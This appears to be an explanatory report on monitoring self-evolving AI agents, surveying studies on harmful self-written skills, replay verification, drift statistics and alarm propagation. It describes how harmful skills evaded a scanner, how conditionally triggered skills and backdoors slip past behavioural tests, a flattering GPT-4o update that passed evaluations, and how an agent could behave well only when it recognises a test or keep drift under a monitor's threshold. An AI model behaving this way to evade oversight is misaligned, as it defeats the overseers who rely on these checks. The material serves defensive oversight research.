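Lin, Deng and colleagues compared two popular agent frameworks, Hermes and OpenClaw, both using GPT-5, in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The researchers tried to make each framework store harmful changes in 40 scenarios, and ran every scenario three times.

Hermes automatically turns its experience into new skills. All 40 harmful changes made this way persisted in all three runs. By default, Hermes's security scanner doesn't check skills the agent has written itself. When the researchers installed the changes by the ordinary route, which the scanner does check, it blocked one of the 40 and partly detected three others.

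OpenClaw queued all 40 proposed changes for the user to approve, so none took effect. The test didn't measure how many of the changes users would have approved.

Some of the harmful skills in the study worked normally until a particular condition arose. A behavioural test would pass such a skill unless the test included that condition, but a reviewer might notice the condition in the code. Monitoring behaviour is therefore a poor substitute for controlling what enters the agent's memory and skills.

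### A deployed model that passed its checks

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is a useful case, although it concerns a model and not an agent with its own permissions. OpenAI later explained that the update had done well in its usual evaluations and that users had liked it in a small comparison. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and released the update.

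One of the changes had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. People often like being flattered, so measuring whether they liked the update was a bad way to detect this fault. Similarly, a monitor that tracked satisfaction would have recorded an improvement in the refund agent, because its customers were happy with their refunds.

More test questions would have helped only if some of them measured flattery. The expert testers had noticed something without a specific test for it, and OpenAI said it would in future let such concerns block a release even when the metrics looked good. A company could similarly have an experienced accountant review a random sample of its purchasing agent's decisions, with the authority to suspend the agent.

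### What 100 matching answers prove

A company can test an agent's claim to be running the approved model by repeating some of the agent's work. In the replay test in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, a checker runs a recorded input through the model the agent claims to use, with the same settings, and compares the new answer with the original. The agent fails the check if the answers differ by more than a set amount.

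Suppose that a fraction p of the agent's answers would fail this check. The probability that n independent checks all succeed is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If all n do succeed, the checker can rule out any p that would have made this result less likely than some small number α. What remains is

p ≤ 1 − α^(1/n).

With 100 checks and α = 0.05, the bound is about 3%. With α = 0.01, which gives 99% confidence, it is 4.5%. If the purchasing agent handles 2,000 invoices a month, a 3% bound still allows about 60 answers that differ from what the approved model would have produced.

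The bound holds only if the checker chooses a random, independent sample of the agent's real work, so 100 old test invoices would not support any claim about new suppliers. The agent must also behave the same way throughout the period, and the recorded inputs must be genuine. Zhou has the sender sign each input so the agent can't replace it later.

Replay has one clear advantage over ordinary tests. The agent can't behave well only when it recognises a test, because it answers before anyone chooses which answers to check.

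Many models don't reproduce their own answers, even with the temperature set to zero. Zhou repeatedly gave the same prompts to nine models from seven providers at that setting. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average match between two answers from the same model ranged from 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.169 for Kimi K2.5. The average match between answers from different models was 0.114, so Kimi K2.5's answers matched each other only slightly better than answers from different models did.

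This makes it hard to choose a threshold. At the best threshold Zhou found for this measure, the shares of same-model pairs wrongly rejected and different-model pairs wrongly accepted add up to about 43%. The 95% bound of 3% also requires all 100 checks to succeed, and an honest agent that fails 1% of checks would pass all 100 only 37% of the time. A company could tolerate a few failures, but the guarantee would be weaker. Three failures in 100 would raise the bound to about 7.6%.

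Replay seems good at detecting a different model. Zhou trained hidden backdoors into three open models, and replaying ten prompts was enough to detect about 99% of the substitutions. The training had also changed the models' ordinary answers, so the checker didn't need to know what triggered the backdoor. But harmless retraining would also change the answers, and replay can't distinguish it from training that adds a backdoor.

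If an agent is supposed to learn, its answers should differ from last month's, so comparing them with a replay of the original configuration would make a better agent look like a substitute. The company can instead save the agent's memory and tools with each answer and restore them for the replay. A matching replay confirms that the current configuration produced the answer, but the company still has to decide whether to approve that configuration.

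If one agent in a chain can't be replayed, the company can also establish less about the others. For example, if the invoice checker's answers aren't reproducible, replaying the payment agent shows only that it processed the checker's output correctly. Zhou therefore recommends putting the most reproducible models in the middle of a chain, or adding a human check after an unreproducible one.

### Why repeated checks need different statistics

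A test with a 5% false-alarm rate is reasonable if the company runs it once. If the company tests an unchanged agent on a fresh sample every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. A self-improving agent creates the opposite problem, false approvals. If it proposes 20 useless edits and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

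Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, uses statistics that stay valid however often someone looks at the results. One of the methods works like a series of bets. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the agent has drifted beyond an agreed tolerance. After t results, each scored from 0 to 1, it has

Eₜ = ∏ exp(λᵢXᵢ − λᵢ²/8),

where Xᵢ is the amount by which result i exceeds the tolerated average and λᵢ is the stake, which the monitor chooses before it sees that result. If the agent is within the tolerance, these bets don't make money on average, and the chance that Eₜ ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. With δ = 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when its money reaches 20 units. The company can check the total every hour without increasing the risk of a false alarm.

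Sengupta, of JPMorgan Chase, applies related methods to an agent's changes to its own instructions and limits. The system runs the current and proposed versions on the same tasks and accepts the change only if a cautious estimate of the difference is high enough. It then writes a certificate, which here means an audit record of the decision and the share of the error budget that the decision used.

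The budget, δ₀, limits the chance of ever accepting a bad change. The test numbered k receives

δₖ = δ₀ / (3.39 k log²(k + 1)).

If the total budget is 5%, the first test may use about 3.1%, the second 0.6% and the tenth 0.03%. These shares add up to 5% no matter how many changes the agent proposes, but later changes need much stronger evidence.

The gate accepted no changes in its own experiment, which used 52 programming tasks. Rejecting every change is safe, but it prevents the company from updating the agent. Sengupta left the gate out of the full system because one round took about 90 minutes, compared with about seven minutes for all the other controls together.

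The experiment also shows that a single run can be misleading. With the gate on and no changes accepted, the agent solved 36 tasks, while a control run with the same configuration solved 29. The full system solved 34. Sengupta presents this as a gain of five over the control, but that gain is smaller than the seven-task difference between the two runs with identical configurations.

The statistical methods have proofs, but Sengupta also hasn't proved that their guarantees hold when the methods are combined in a system where the agent's changes affect the data used to judge it. The tests measured success at programming, so a company that wants to prevent unsafe changes would have to score safety as well.

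This gap matters less for an ordinary monitor with fixed test tasks and an outside scorer. I think a company with such a monitor should use anytime-valid statistics for its alarms, even if it doesn't use them to approve changes.

### Passing an alarm to dependent agents

When one agent drifts, the agents that use its output may make mistakes even if they haven't changed. Narayanan and Nagaraj's system therefore keeps a map of which agents depend on which. If it suspends an agent, it also blocks every agent that depends on that one, directly or through others, but it doesn't pass on an alarm that only calls for human review.

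They simulated 17 agents and made one of the four most important ones fail. The system blocked the six agents that depended on it and left the other ten running. One of the six was blocked even though it also received data from a healthy agent. This rule makes sense because one bad input can be enough to spoil an agent's work. VERA's rule for revocation lets a helper continue if it has one remaining authorisation, which also makes sense because one valid grant can be enough to authorise the work.

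Each blocked agent also gets 15 points for every failed agent it depends on and 5 for every blocked one. Staff can use these scores to see which agents are most exposed to the failure.

The drift monitor flagged all seven affected agents and none of the others, but this is weak evidence because the agents were sets of random numbers with no language model, and the researchers had added a large shift to only those seven. The simulation shows that the software follows its rules, but not how often a real agent's drift harms the agents that depend on it.

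False alarms also do more harm when they spread from one agent to others. If four important agents each have a 5% chance of a false alarm in a monitoring period, the chance of at least one is about 19%. These alarms start as requests for review but become suspensions if nobody resolves them within two days. Ordinary variation in one agent could therefore stop most of a company's agents over a long weekend.

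When a provider releases a new model, Narayanan and Nagaraj's scheme suspends the agent, discards its baseline and requires a new approval. This is sensible, because the old distances may no longer mean anything. But it also means that the monitor can't show whether the agent is still the approved one after a model change, which is when the company is most likely to ask.

### What a monitor is likely to miss

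A monitor can provide good evidence that an agent has changed, but showing that it hasn't changed in any way that matters is much harder.

Rare harm is the main difficulty. If the purchasing agent pays a fraudulent invoice once in every 1,000 jobs, 100 random tests will miss the problem about 90% of the time. More tests help if the harm is random, but they help much less if it depends on a condition the testers don't know about, such as a particular supplier's name. For payments, an effect ceiling and a check on each account number are better protection, because they work even when the monitor has missed the change.

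Most alarms may also be false. If five out of 1,000 agents have changed in a harmful way, a test that detects 90% of harmful changes with a 5% false-alarm rate will raise about four or five true alarms and about 50 false ones. Staff who find nothing wrong nine times out of ten may stop looking carefully. A second, independent test before any suspension would remove many of the false alarms but would add some delay.

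A monitor that keeps updating its baseline can miss slow change. Suppose the agent approves 1% of invoices without an order in January and one percentage point more each month. If the company compares each month only with the previous one, no single step looks alarming, but by December the agent is approving 12%. The company should keep the original baseline as well as the recent one, and require a person to approve any replacement of the original.

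An agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which is especially likely if the tasks are fixed and the agent keeps memories of them. The company can delete those memories, vary the details and mix the tests with real work, but it must then ensure that a test invoice never leads to a real payment. Sampling past decisions, as in replay, avoids the problem, although some of the harm will already have happened. Narayanan and Nagaraj also acknowledge that an attacker who knows the baseline could change the agent's behaviour while keeping its measured distance below the threshold.

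A company can reasonably use monitoring to decide when to investigate an agent or reduce its permissions, but it shouldn't treat a lack of alerts as grounds for giving the agent more authority.

### Field data that would settle the question

Most available experiments test an agent before and after a short period of learning. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey that draws on 683 papers, found little evidence about what happens when an agent resumes learning after a repair. It calls for studies that follow agents over time and check whether a harmful influence comes back.

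A useful field study would follow perhaps 1,000 working agents for ten months. The companies running them would record every change to each agent's model, memory, tools and permissions, along with every harmful effect. They would also keep a frozen copy of each approved agent and give it the same tasks in isolation, to help tell whether a change in behaviour came from the agent or its surroundings.

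The monitors would run silently at first so that alarms didn't change the outcome, while ordinary safety controls stayed on. Reviewers who didn't know which agents had raised alarms would then examine all the agents with known problems and a random sample of the rest. If harmful changes occurred in 1% of agent-months, the study would contain about 100 harmful changes, enough to measure a detection rate of 90% to within about six percentage points. Measuring detection of rarer harms would require planted changes, including some that depend on hidden conditions.

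The most important comparison would be between monitoring and the simple rule of reviewing an agent whenever its components change. If monitoring found most harmful changes before they did damage, and required fewer hours of review, companies would have good reason to let agents learn between approvals. If it mainly found problems that were already evident from the list of changes, or found them only after money had been lost, companies would do better to spend those hours reviewing the changes.
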